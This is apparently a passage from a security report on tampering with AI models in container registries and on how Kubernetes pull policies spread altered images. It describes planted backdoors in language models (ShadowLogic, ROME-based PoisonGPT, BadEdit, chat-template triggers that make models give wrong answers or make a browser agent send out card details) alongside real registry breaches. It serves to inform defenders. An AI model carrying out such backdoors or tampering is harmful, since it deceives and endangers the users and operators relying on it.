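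In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) edited the ONNX graphs of two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B, directly. They gave each model 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests and recorded the numbers that passed through its layers. The average difference between the two sets of recordings corresponds roughly to the model's tendency to refuse. They then added nodes to the graph that cancel this tendency when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attack's success rate rose from 0 to 62 percent for Phi-3 and to 70 percent for Llama. Responses took about 1.2 percent longer, which adds 5 milliseconds to a typical 400-millisecond response.

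A backdoor added to the model's graph leaves the original weights unchanged, so a tool that hashes only the weights won't detect it. A hash of the complete file will change, however. Removing the backdoor is harder than detecting it. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), pruning can disable simple backdoors that run along a single path, but not those spread over several parts of the graph.

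### Edited facts and poisoned chat templates

An intruder can also change single facts in a language model. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published ROME, a method that changes one fact by adjusting the weights of a single layer. In their best-known example, the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The French company Mithril Security used ROME in 2023 for a demonstration called PoisonGPT. It altered a copy of GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, to output that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. The altered copy's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points on the benchmark Mithril chose. BadEdit, published in 2024, adapted this kind of editing to plant backdoors and needed only 15 examples.

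The newest attacks change the chat template and leave the weights and graph alone. A GGUF file usually contains this template, a short program that runs on every request. It assembles the conversation into the text the model reads and marks which parts come from the user, the model and the operator. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to such templates. If the user's message contains a chosen phrase, the altered template inserts a hidden instruction above the operator's own. Otherwise it produces the same text as the original.

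They tested this on 18 models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. In one experiment, the phrase was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 percent. With only the phrase or only the altered template, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were hard to spot. Asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model said a doctor, but the correct answer was a priest.

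The researchers also altered the template of a model that controlled a web browser. In all four trials in which the agent reached a checkout page, it sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. Four trials is a small sample, but in a larger test with simulated agent tasks, the attack succeeded 61 and 69 percent of the time with two models and 19 percent with Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute the lower rate to Qwen3-8B running out of room for its reasoning or focusing on the user's task, and don't consider it a safety feature.

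In one scenario, an attacker uploads a poisoned GGUF file to a public site and waits for people to download it. Hugging Face's automated scans passed such files. An intruder with write access to a company's registry could make the same edit to a GGUF file there, without persuading anyone to choose a new model. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack outside GGUF, on templates that come with a model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units the model reads.

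### Files that run code when a program loads them

All of these alterations change the model's answers. Some file formats also let an intruder run code on the machine that loads the model. Verma and Patel name pickle and older PyTorch files as the main examples in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*. They cite a study by the software company JFrog that found malicious code in about 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face.

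Safetensors removes this danger because it stores no code, but it doesn't protect against altered weights. A Safetensors file in which the toy classifier's sticker weight is 10 instead of 0 is valid and loads as safely as the original. The format also covers only the weights, while the settings, the chat template and any accompanying code are in other files, which an intruder may be able to edit as well.

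ONNX and GGUF files don't contain general Python code, but the programs that load them can have bugs. ONNX's *External Data Security* describes how a crafted model could point to "weights" outside its own folder, making the loader read or overwrite other files. It could also specify an enormous length for its weights and exhaust the machine's memory. The developers have added several layers of checks against this. Fogel and colleagues mention a 2024 vulnerability in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, that let a chat template execute arbitrary code. Running templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment, fixes that problem but doesn't stop a poisoned template from inserting a hidden instruction, because templates are designed to insert text.

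How much protection a model format gives depends on how the model is packaged. If the model and the serving program share an image, an intruder who wants to run code can change the program, and Safetensors does not prevent that. KServe runs a modelcar as a container too, so an intruder who replaced one could add their own program. Verma and Patel warn of this kind of attack, in which someone bundles a malicious script with legitimate weights. Safetensors gives the most protection when the registry holds a plain artifact and the serving program comes from somewhere else.

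An intruder who can run code can do far more than one who can only change a model's answers. But malicious code tends to leave traces that ordinary security software looks for, such as unfamiliar processes and connections to unknown addresses. An altered weight leaves none of these traces, because the server does the same calculation with a different number.

### What limits the intruder

RAND's *Model Manipulation* rates this kind of attack as moderately difficult, with severe consequences, and says it requires some knowledge of model development. To alter the traffic detector in a targeted way, the intruder has to know which output means "phone" and how the program scales the pictures. The container image will often include both, because the serving program needs the same information. Oliveira and Fiser found the configuration of a traffic inspection model in an open registry. The intruder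 also needs some sample pictures. Swapping two labels or editing a chat template takes much less skill than planting a backdoor in the weights.

In the image experiments described here, the researchers put their triggers into digital pictures at a fixed position. A backdoor that worked on those pictures might not react to a physical trigger, such as a sticker on a moving car, because the sticker would appear at different sizes and angles and in different light.

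Later fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor, but the effect varies between studies. After five rounds of further training, Hong and colleagues' backdoors still worked on 88 to 100 percent of pictures with a trigger. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried the same technique, a single round removed the backdoor. The results probably differ because Hong and colleagues continued training on the same kind of pictures, while Bober-Irizar and colleagues switched from German to Belgian traffic signs. The technique had also worked less well for Bober-Irizar and colleagues before any further training.

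Whether a backdoor can survive fine-tuning rarely matters to an intruder in a registry. The file there is the finished product, and engineers who want to improve it normally go back to their own training files, so their next version completely replaces the altered one. Survival matters more for a model that other people download and build on.

Quantisation means storing weights with fewer bits, which rounds them. If the toy classifier stored its weights in eight bits, with steps of about 0.03, changing a weight by 0.01 would usually have no effect, but a change from 0 to 10 would remain after rounding. Hong and colleagues didn't report testing quantisation, but they added random noise to the weights, which is a similar disturbance, and their backdoors remained more than 98 percent effective. Engineers also tend to quantise a model before they distribute it, so the intruder can edit the rounded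 weights directly.

Tests on the affected cases are more likely to reveal tampering. Fifty pictures of cars with yellow stickers would expose the altered toy model, and separate accuracy figures for each category would reveal a pruned model. A backdoor is harder to test for because only the intruder knows to look for stickers, although some detection methods search for unknown triggers.

A company normally tests a model before pushing it to the registry, so those tests miss any changes an intruder makes there. Unless somebody repeats the tests on the file that the cluster has pulled, even a detector with its two labels swapped would reach the cameras.

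## How a replaced image reaches a running service

Suppose the intruder has altered detector.onnx. The city's cameras still get results from the original file. To change those results, the intruder has to put the altered file where the company's machines will fetch it. If the registry accepts uploads, this takes one push and no access to the machines.

### The tag stays the same

The intruder builds an image that matches the original except for the model, and pushes it under the company's own name and tag. The registry stores the new manifest and moves the tag to it:

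```
before   traffic/detector:v3  ->  sha256:e3b7...   model layer 5d92...
after    traffic/detector:v3  ->  sha256:19ad...   model layer c60f...
```

The company's configuration still says traffic/detector:v3, exactly as it did before, so the next machine to pull v3 gets the altered image.

Tags in Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to source code, have the same weakness. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (2026), a large study, found that people do alter Git tags in practice. Its data include a supply-chain attack in which a familiar tag kept its name while the code behind it changed.

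The usual hash check doesn't reveal the swap because it only compares the layers with the manifest from the same registry, and the intruder supplied that manifest along with the altered layer. The machine could detect the swap only if it already had the expected manifest hash, e3b7.

An encrypted connection doesn't protect against a replaced image. TLS lets the machine verify that it has reached registry.example.com and that nobody changed the data on the way. Both checks pass here because the altered image is in the real registry and arrives intact. TLS does block a different attack, in which someone on the network substitutes a false manifest.

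A checksum stored beside the model catches accidental damage but not tampering, because an intruder who can replace the model can replace the checksum too. Writing the checksum into the serving program has the same problem if the program is in the same image. Oliveira and Fiser recommend checksums but don't say where to keep them.

### Pull policies and cached copies

Pushing the altered image does not affect containers that are already running, because they loaded the original weights into memory when they started and keep using them until they stop. The altered model can load only when a container starts after the machine has pulled the image again.

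On each machine in a cluster, a Kubernetes program called the kubelet starts the containers. It follows one of three pull policies:

- Under Always, the machine looks up the tag's current digest every time a container starts, and downloads any layers it lacks.
- Under IfNotPresent, it pulls the image only if it has no copy under that name.
- Under Never, it uses a copy that is already on the machine or fails to start the container.

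According to Kubernetes' *Images*, the cluster sets a policy based on the image's name if the engineer doesn't choose one. An image with the tag "latest" or no tag gets Always. An image with any other tag, or with a digest, gets IfNotPresent. The camera company's v3 image would therefore get IfNotPresent, and a machine with a copy of the original would keep using it no matter how many times the container restarted.

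Kubernetes chooses the image pull policy only once, when someone first creates the deployment. If the engineers started with the "latest" tag and switched to v3 later, the policy would still be Always.

Huawei Cloud's *Configuring an Image Pull Policy* warns customers that if they build a new image without changing the tag, machines that already hold the old image won't pull the new one under the IfNotPresent policy. The same behaviour slows the spread of an altered image during an attack, because those machines keep using their cached copy.

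Some security advice can speed the delivery of a tampered image. Datadog's *Image pull policy of container is not always* describes a rule that flags any container with an ordinary tag whose pull policy isn't Always. The rule exempts images named by digest. Under Always, a container that restarts gets whatever image the tag now points to, whether that is a security fix or a saboteur's replacement. Kubernetes also recommends forcing Always on clusters that several customers share, because one customer's containers could otherwise use private images that another customer's containers had already pulled.

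The download is unlikely to attract attention. A machine that ran the original image already has the Linux and Python layers, which make up 440 of the image's 540 megabytes, so it downloads only the new model layer and a few kilobytes of settings, the same amount as for a genuine model update.

Under IfNotPresent, a machine keeps using whichever version of v3 it has cached, so one that pulled the altered image will go on using it after the company has moved the tag back to the original.

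Changing a registry password can also trigger a pull. By default, recent versions of Kubernetes check a container's credentials for a private image even when the machine already has a copy, and new credentials require a fresh pull. If a company responded to a break-in by changing its registry password before restoring the tag, machines that still had the good image could pull the altered one.

### Restarts, new machines, releases and builds

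Containers restart often because programs crash and machines need updates. Under Always, any restart after the swap loads the altered model. Under IfNotPresent, a restart on the same machine is harmless. But when a machine shuts down for maintenance, Kubernetes restarts its containers elsewhere, possibly on a machine that has never held the image and must download the altered one.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when a cluster grows at rush hour. Newly rented machines normally have no cached copies, so they pull v3 from the registry under either policy. Because each machine pulls images separately, two machines in the same cluster can run different models under the same name.

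Automated releases can spread the image faster. Companies commonly build their images with automated pipelines, as Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues note in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026). If such a pipeline tests traffic/detector:v3 and deploys traffic/detector:v3 ten minutes later, it may deploy an image it never tested. Some companies also use a tool that watches a tag and restarts the service whenever the tag points to a new image. The intruder then doesn't have to wait for a crash or a busy hour, because pushing the image triggers the release.

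The altered image can also become part of other images. Suppose a second team at the company sells a parking system and builds its image on top of traffic/detector:v3. The next time its build server runs, it pulls the altered image, adds the parking software and pushes the result as parking/system:v8. The new image has its own name and digest and comes from the company's build server. Restoring the detector's tag doesn't repair the parking image, so the parking team has to rebuild it on the original detector image, and every machine that runs v8 has to pull the new build.

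Two features of layers limit the damage. If the parking team adds its own detector.onnx at the same path, that file hides the altered one. The manifest of parking/system:v8 also still lists layer c60f, so once the company knows that digest, it can search its registry for every image that contains the layer.

### Twenty copies of the detector

Suppose the camera company runs 20 copies of the detector, each on its own machine, from the tag v3 with the pull policy Always. At ten in the morning, an intruder moves the tag to an altered image, but the running copies don't change. At noon, five copies restart and pull the altered image. If the cluster spreads requests evenly, 25 percent of pictures now go to the altered model.

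The city photographs about a thousand cars with yellow stickers a day. About 250 of these pictures now reach an altered copy, which has the sticker backdoor from the toy classifier and labels them all "phone". The other 750 get the same answers as before.

The fault looks intermittent. When a driver complains and an engineer sends the same picture through the service again, there is a 75 percent chance that it reaches an original copy and gets the right answer. If the engineer tries four times, there is a 32 percent chance (0.75^4) that all four attempts reach original copies. The configuration doesn't show which copies differ, since all 20 list the same image name. To find the cause, the engineer would have to compare the digests that the copies are running, or notice that all the wrong answers come from the same five machines.

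A cruder alteration would be easier to spot. If the intruder had swapped the two labels, the altered copies would be right 5 percent of the time instead of 95. Accuracy across the whole service would fall to 72.5 percent (0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 5).

Requests don't always spread evenly across the copies of the service. If each camera keeps a connection open to one copy, a quarter of the cameras get wrong results every time and the rest never do. The company might then blame the cameras and send someone to clean the lenses.

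At rush hour, Kubernetes starts another 20 copies on new machines, and all of them pull the altered image, so 25 of the 40 copies now run it. The error rate rises with the traffic, as it would if the service were overloaded. That evening the company discovers the swap, moves the tag back and restarts everything. The table shows how many copies run the altered model after each event, depending on how the deployment names the image and on the pull policy.

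| Event | Tag, Always | Tag, IfNotPresent | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder moves the tag | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Five copies restart on the same machines | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Twenty more copies start on new machines | 25 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Company restores the tag, and all copies restart on the same machines | 0 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Neither pull policy is safe when the image is referenced by a tag. With `Always`, a service picks up the altered model sooner but also drops it sooner. With `IfNotPresent`, machines that already have the original image keep using it, but new machines pull the altered copy and keep that. The Kubernetes documentation warns that ordinary changes to a tag can cause the same mixture of old and new code, and recommends using a digest to prevent it.

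### Naming the image by digest

In the last column of the table, the configuration names the image as traffic/detector@sha256:e3b7. The intruder can still move v3, but no machine looks it up. The five copies that restart use the cached original. The new machines request e3b7 from the registry, which normally still has the original manifest because moving a tag doesn't delete what it used to point to. If the registry sent them 19ad instead, the hash wouldn't match and the pull would fail, even over an unencrypted connection.

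An intruder who can also delete images could remove e3b7. The new machines then couldn't start the service, and Kubernetes would keep retrying at intervals that grow to five minutes. The company would be short of capacity at rush hour, but somebody would notice, and no driver would get a false fine from an altered model.

Pinning an image this way means someone has to put a new digest into the configuration for every release, and people can't tell the version from the digest's 64 characters. Kubernetes accepts a tag and a digest together and uses only the digest to pull, so engineers can keep "v3" as a label for themselves. Its general advice for production is to avoid "latest" and use "a meaningful tag such as v1.42.0 and/or a digest". But a tag alone doesn't protect against tampering unless the registry forbids changes to existing tags, because an attacker with write access can otherwise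 move v1.42.0 as easily as "latest".

It also matters where the digest comes from. Some Kubernetes add-ons replace a tag with its current digest whenever someone creates a workload. All copies of that workload then run the same image, but if the intruder has already moved the tag, they all run the altered one. The safest source is the build server, which can record the digest when it pushes the image. Base images also need to be pulled by digest. Deploying parking/system:v8 by digest does not protect the service if the build server had already pulled the altered detector by its tag and built the image on top of it.

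Even confidential computing can leave this gap open. It uses special processors that let a customer verify which software a rented machine has started. *C8s* (2026), a design for using such hardware with Kubernetes, points out that this check covers the software present at start-up but not the container image, which the machine pulls afterwards. One remedy it proposes is to add a list of permitted digests to the configuration that the hardware verifies.

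### Trend Micro's simulation

Oliveira and Fiser acted out an attack of this kind in what they call a controlled mock-up environment. They skipped the search for a target and assumed that the attacker had already found the open registry. Their account has three phases:

1. **Pipeline access.** The attacker enters the registry without a password and pulls the target image.
2. **AI tampering.** The attacker extracts the ONNX model, studies its structure, picks out layers or weights to change, and changes them. Extracting the model can be awkward, depending on how the image is built.
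3. **Supply chain compromise.** The attacker packs the altered model back into the image and pushes it to the registry.

The published account ends with the push of the replaced image. It doesn't report that a service pulled the image and gave wrong answers, and it includes no measurements of the effect on a model, such as accuracy figures from before or after the change. Oliveira and Fiser list leaked training data and inflated confidence scores among the possible consequences of tampering, but report no test of either.

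The simulation therefore adds little to what the registry and Kubernetes documentation already implies. Backdoor experiments by other groups, which did measure accuracy, provide the evidence that an altered model can pass for a good one.

Oliveira and Fiser also write that an attacker could automate the whole process, from scanning for registries to pushing altered images. This is plausible for the scanning, pulling and pushing. A targeted change to a model is harder to automate, because the tool would have to determine what each unfamiliar model does and what its outputs mean.

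### The MITRE ATLAS record

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) that ATLAS now comes out monthly. Security teams use it as a shared vocabulary, so an entry there can make an attack look better established than it is.

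MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists Trend Micro's research as case AML.CS0028, "AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack". The record has nine steps and doesn't mention the mock-up. In the first four steps, the researchers found real registries, pulled images, identified the models inside and so gained full access to those models. The remaining five steps describe what an adversary would gain or could do next. An adversary "could manipulate the weights", automated pipelines "could pull the adversary's images", and the model "may misclassify inputs".

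The record also seems to combine Trend Micro's two studies. Its date of 26 September 2023 and its figure of more than 20,000 images match the first study, which found no AI images. The 1,453 models come from the later study.

MITRE classes the case as an "Exercise". *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), from CTID, a MITRE research centre, says the case studies come from "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises". A red team is a group of testers who play the attacker. "Exercise" therefore means that researchers did the work, though not necessarily that they carried out every step, and the record lists Trend Micro's own team as the actor. MITRE classes the malicious models that the security company ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face as an "Incident" with an unknown actor.

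In its announcement, Trend Micro says the case is based on "a real-world data poisoning attack", which contradicts MITRE's label. "Data poisoning" is also the wrong term, since it normally means tampering with training data, and the record describes changes to finished models. Elsewhere in the announcement, the company more accurately calls the basis "a real-world scenario".

ATLAS has a separate entry for the method, "Container Registry" (AML.T0010.004). MITRE defines it as pushing a manipulated image over an existing name or tag, so that users and automated pipelines pull it. MITRE adds that the image may contain an altered model. It created the entry in April 2024, a year before it added Trend Micro's case.

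ATLAS also grades the evidence for each method. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as shown to work in research, "Demonstrated" as effective in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" as used by an attacker in a real incident. The container registry method is graded "Demonstrated". That grade is generous if it rests on Trend Micro's case, because Trend Micro reported no effect on a model in its simulation. MITRE grades supply-chain attacks through data, AI software and downloaded models as "Realized", but in its July 2026 release it had not given that grade to attacks through a container registry.

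## Cases of outside write access to registries used for AI

Outsiders have gained write access to the registries behind at least two AI services, SAP AI Core and Hugging Face Spaces. In both cases they were researchers from the security company Wiz, who reported the problem to the owner and don't describe changing any images. In 2026 criminals put malicious images on public registries under trusted names, but those images contained software tools, and the criminals were after passwords.

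### A training job at SAP

SAP, the German business software company, runs a cloud service called AI Core, where customers train and run AI models on shared machines. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how the researchers began as an ordinary customer with basic permissions. They submitted the kind of job customers use for training, and SAP's cluster started a container that ran whatever code the job contained. This step required no security flaw, because the service is designed to run customers' code.

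SAP restricted such code in two main ways. An admission controller, which checks new workloads before the cluster accepts them, rejected dangerous settings such as running as the system's administrator. A helper container filtered the job's network traffic to keep the code from contacting other machines inside SAP. But the filter exempted its own traffic, and the admission controller allowed customers to run their containers under the filter's user account. The researchers ran their container under that account, and its traffic passed unfiltered.

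Several services on the internal network asked for no password:

- A logging service disclosed keys to a large store of logs, which SAP says weren't sensitive.
- Six file shares held customers' code and training data, sorted by customer number. Anyone on the network could read and edit the files.
- A server called Tiller, which installs software on a Kubernetes cluster, returned the passwords for SAP's internal container registry and its Artifactory server to anyone who queried it. The passwords allowed both reading and writing.

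Tiller also accepted installation requests from anyone on the network. The researchers used it to start a container with full control of the cluster. From there they found a key to a third store, SAP's images on Google's container registry, and confirmed that the key also allowed writing.

With these credentials, an attacker could have replaced software that SAP used to run AI Core. An attacker could also have tampered with a customer's model without using a registry. Someone in control of the cluster could have changed the model inside the customer's running container, and the open file shares offered a way to alter the data before training. The cluster also stored customers' credentials, including the Docker Hub login SAP used to pull the researchers' images. If another customer had supplied a login that could push as well as pull, an attacker could have replaced images in that customer's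 repositories.

Wiz reports that it could "read and modify" SAP's images but describes no modification. It also writes that nobody compromised customer data, and Infosecurity Magazine attributes that statement to SAP. The statement covers only customer data, and neither Wiz nor the magazine says whether SAP compared its images with known good copies.

Wiz reported the flaws to SAP on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first one and changed the exposed passwords on 16 February, but twelve days later Wiz's researchers bypassed the fix using two new flaws. SAP had patched all five by 15 May, and Wiz published its account in July. Kovacs points out in *SAP AI Core Vulnerabilities Allowed Service Takeover, Customer Data Access* that an attacker would have needed basic permissions on the platform, which limits the possible attackers to SAP's customers and anyone who had stolen a customer's login.

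### The shared registry at Hugging Face

Earlier in 2024, Wiz had tested Hugging Face, which runs models and applications for its users as well as hosting their files. The researchers broke into two separate parts of the platform. They used a malicious model to break into one, and reached the registry through the other by a different method.

The malicious model was a copy of GPT-2, a small language model, saved as a pickle file that ran the researchers' code when Hugging Face loaded it. Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels the ones it considers dangerous, but it let users run them anyway because many people still relied on the format. The code ran in a Kubernetes cluster, where a common weak default in Amazon's Kubernetes service let the researchers take on the host machine's permissions and read secrets that could have given them access to other customers' models. Their GPT-2 still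 answered ordinary questions, but it ran a command whenever the prompt contained a chosen keyword. This backdoor was in the code that handled the model's answers, so it required no change to the weights.

Wiz researchers reached an internal Hugging Face registry through Spaces, the part of Hugging Face that hosts small AI applications. A user supplies a Dockerfile, and Hugging Face builds an image from it and runs the result. The researchers found the running container well isolated. But some Dockerfile commands run earlier, while the image is being built, and Hugging Face built images in a different environment. That environment was connected to the registry, which stored the finished layers for many customers. Wiz writes that it was possible to "pull and push (thus overwrite) all the images" there.

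An attacker could therefore have replaced other customers' applications, along with any models stored in the same images. Wiz doesn't say how many of those images contained weights.

The evidence for write access is Wiz's own statement, since the company doesn't describe a test push. Dark Reading's *Critical Bugs Put Hugging Face AI Platform in a 'Pickle'* repeats the finding without independent confirmation. In its reply, Hugging Face acknowledges that Wiz found shortcomings in its isolated computing environments and writes that it has "resolved all issues related to the exploit". The reply discusses pickle files at length but never mentions the registry. Hugging Face published it alongside Wiz's findings and disputed none of them, which gives the findings some support, although by then it was also a customer of Wiz. Wiz's advice to require authentication "even for internal container registries"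 suggests that this registry didn't require it.

### Open from the inside

A similar case involved a service unrelated to AI, a Semmle site that built other people's source code and searched it for bugs. In *Docker Registry HTTP API v2 exposed in HTTP without authentication*, the pseudonymous researcher thehackerish (2020) describes working from inside the container where Semmle built a submitted project and finding a registry that required no password on a neighbouring machine, probably the host. The researcher copied one repository, then asked to begin an upload, much as Unit 42 did in its survey. The registry accepted the request, and the researcher stopped there to avoid altering Semmle's images. Semmle closed the report as resolved.

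All three companies ran strangers' code as part of their normal business and relied on isolation to keep it away from their other systems. Once the isolation failed, little else protected their registries. Semmle's required no login, and apparently neither did Hugging Face's. SAP's required one, but an unprotected server on the same network exposed the password.

Scans of the public internet would probably have missed all three registries, because the researchers could reach them only from inside. The several thousand open registries such scans have found therefore don't include registries like these, and nobody has counted them. One internal registry can also affect many more people than a forgotten server on a rented machine. Hugging Face's registry held images for many customers, and SAP's held software for a service its customers shared.

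This weakness is hard to avoid in AI services because training a model means running the customer's code, and loading a pickle file can also run it. Wiz's report on SAP was the third in a series on AI providers, after Hugging Face and Replicate. Wiz attributes the problem to poor separation between customers' code and the provider's own systems.

### Malicious images under trusted names

The attackers in the 2026 cases had no need for an open registry, because they used the publishers' own credentials or release systems.

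The attackers first targeted Trivy, a free program that checks container images for known security flaws. It is developed by Aqua Security, which also ran the 2023 survey of exposed registries. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automation on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. In late February, they used it to steal a powerful access token, which works like a password for programs. Aqua replaced its credentials at the start of March but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used those to make Aqua's release system publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4.

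Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) traces what happened next on Docker Hub:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March, 18:24 | Malicious image appears under the tags "0.69.4" and "latest" |
| 19 March, 22:20 | Aqua deletes the 0.69.4 image |
| 20 March, 03:26 | Attackers point "latest" at malicious content again |
| 22 March | Attackers push 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 and move "latest" once more |
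| 23 March, 01:26 | Aqua deletes both images |

According to its own timeline, Aqua thought it had contained the attack at about 20:38 on the first evening, but the attackers moved the tag again almost seven hours later. Docker couldn't have recognised the pushes as unauthorised because they used Aqua's valid credentials and looked like its normal activity.

A machine that pulled 0.69.3, the last clean release, was safe even if it used the tag, but one that pulled "latest" at the wrong moment got the malicious image. On GitHub, old version numbers gave almost no protection because the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, a companion tool that runs Trivy automatically. They disguised the changes by copying each original version's author, date and description.

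The malicious Trivy still scanned images and reported results, while a second program searched the machine for cloud keys, server logins and registry passwords. Aqua deleted the malicious releases, restored the tags, revoked credentials and hired the incident-response firm Sygnia. Aqua has found no sign that its commercial products were affected. It says it builds them in a separate system that adopts new Trivy code only after a delay and a review.

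Some of the stolen passwords led to an attack on Checkmarx, another security company, which makes a free scanner for configuration files called KICS. *У компании Checkmarx похитили данные из приватных репозиториев на GitHub* (2026), in the Russian security magazine Xakep, reports that Checkmarx traced the break-in to the Trivy attack. The intruders got into its GitHub account on 23 March, and Checkmarx tried to remove them but failed. On 22 April they replaced KICS images in the company's official Docker Hub repository, where the malicious tags were live for 84 minutes. WeAreDevelopers' *How Docker caught a supply chain attack in 83 minutes*, a conference announcement, adds that the altered scanner encrypted its scan results and sent them out. Checkmarx revoked its credentials and brought in outside investigators.

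The case closest to AI happened the same month. Companies use elementary-data to watch for anomalies in their data and, according to Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new supply chain threat*, in machine learning systems. Xakep's *В PyPI скомпрометировали пакет elementary-data, который скачивают 1,1 млн раз в месяц* (2026) describes how an attacker posted a comment on GitHub that a flawed workflow executed as code. The attacker obtained a token this way and used it to start the project's release pipeline. The pipeline built a malicious version, published it on the main public index of Python packages, and pushed a matching image to GitHub's container registry under the tags "0.23.3" and "latest".

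The malicious version of elementary-data stayed available for about twelve hours, until a user noticed it and warned the developers. They released a clean version, fixed the workflow and audited their other workflows. Pulling the image by digest wouldn't have protected someone who took the new digest from the build server, because that server had built the malicious image.

The table compares how the outsiders got to each registry and what they changed.

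| Case | Starting point | Barrier at the registry | Reported changes to images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semmle, disclosed 2020 | Build of a submitted project | None | None |
| Hugging Face Spaces, 2024 | Build of a customer's application | Apparently none | None |
| SAP AI Core, 2024 | Customer's training job | Password, available from an unprotected server | None |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Stolen token for the project's automation | Login, which the attackers had | Added a password stealer |
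| KICS, April 2026 | Access gained through the Trivy attack | Login, which the attackers had | Added a program that stole scan results |
| elementary-data, April 2026 | Flaw in a GitHub workflow | Login, which the release pipeline had | Added a password stealer |

In the Trivy attack, attackers moved a tag, and anyone who pulled that tag received the attackers' image. The Trend Micro simulation left this out. The attack seems to fit MITRE's definition of the container registry method, but four months later MITRE still hadn't graded that method "Realized", perhaps because Trivy isn't an AI system.

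### Has anyone altered weights this way?

No public case shows altered weights reaching a production service through an exposed registry. The people who got into registries belonging to AI services were researchers, and they reported no changes. Criminals have changed container images, but they altered the programs in them rather than model weights.

Malicious models on public sites mostly follow the pattern of a Hugging Face repository that HiddenLayer found in May 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* that the repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The attackers used the model only as bait, and the repository's instructions told visitors to run a script that installed a password stealer. The repository showed 244,000 downloads, but HiddenLayer considers that number almost certainly inflated.

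Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that, after a break-in that July, the company verified that its container images were clean and found no evidence of tampering with public models.

Altering weights may be a poor way to make money. An intruder can use a stolen password immediately, as in the Checkmarx case, but earns nothing from a false traffic fine. Anyone who can replace an image can also add a password stealer to it, which takes much less skill than planting a backdoor in a neural network. Fewer people have a reason to change a model's answers, such as a driver trying to avoid fines, a competitor or a hostile government. They would want the change to go unnoticed for as long as possible.

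### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

People found the malicious images of 2026 through clues that altered weights wouldn't leave. Burckhardt (2026), of the security company Socket, noted that Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 had appeared on Docker Hub without matching releases on GitHub. Both images also contained traces of a known password stealer. An intruder who overwrote the camera company's v3 would reuse an existing version number, and changing the weights would add no malware to the image.

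A flaw in Docker Hub shows that tampering is hard to rule out even with good records. From August 2024 until 30 September 2026, it let one user push, pull and delete images as another, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Fixes Critical Two-Year-Old Hub Flaw That Let One User Push Images* (2026). The cause was a feature for turning a personal account into an organisation with a named owner. When someone converted an account, its access tokens then worked as the new owner's, and Docker did not ask the owner for consent or notify them.

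Docker examined about 304,000 pushes made with such tokens and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Every push had gone either to the converted organisation or to its named owner. An attacker would also have pushed to the owner's repositories, so Docker checked whether the same people controlled both accounts, and in the large majority of cases they did. For the rest, Docker analysed the highest-risk public images without running them and found no malware or tampering. This analysis had a fair chance of detecting a password stealer but little chance of detecting a changed model weight, and it could not have detected changes to models in private images, which it did not cover.

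Most owners of open registries know far less than Docker did. A registry without a login can at best record the network address an image was pushed from, not which user pushed it. An owner who has neither access logs nor a separate record of the original digests has almost no evidence to investigate.

Companies also have less reason to publish this kind of incident. Aqua and Checkmarx could hardly avoid disclosing theirs, because outside users needed to change their passwords quickly. If the camera company found a swapped detector in its private registry, it could restore the original and tell nobody. It might be especially reluctant to admit that it had helped fine innocent drivers.

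Nor can careful researchers supply the missing case, because that would mean sabotaging a stranger's model.

How strongly the lack of public reports suggests that incidents are rare depends on how often incidents become public. As a rough model, suppose each incident has the same chance *q* of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that *n* incidents all stay hidden is then (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* were 50 percent, ten incidents would all stay hidden about 0.1 percent of the time, so the lack of reports would be strong evidence that there had been fewer than ten. If *q* were 5 percent, ten incidents would all stay hidden about 60 percent of the time, and fifty would do so about 8 percent of the time.

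Nobody has measured *q* for altered weights, but 5 percent seems more realistic than 50. At 5 percent, the absence of public reports makes hundreds of incidents very unlikely but is only weak evidence against a handful. At 1 percent, there would be a 37 percent chance that a hundred incidents had all stayed hidden.

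## Who may write to a registry: access controls

A company has good reason to stop strangers from pushing to its registry, even without a known case of altered weights. It can check whether a request may reach the registry, who is making it, what that account may do in this repository, and whether an existing tag may be reassigned, and then log what happened.

### What each control stops

A company can put its registry on an internal address, or set a firewall to accept connections only from its build server and its cluster. Internet scans would then miss the camera company's registry even if it had no password. Customers of a cloud registry can get much the same effect with a private endpoint, which keeps traffic inside their cloud network, if they also switch off public access.

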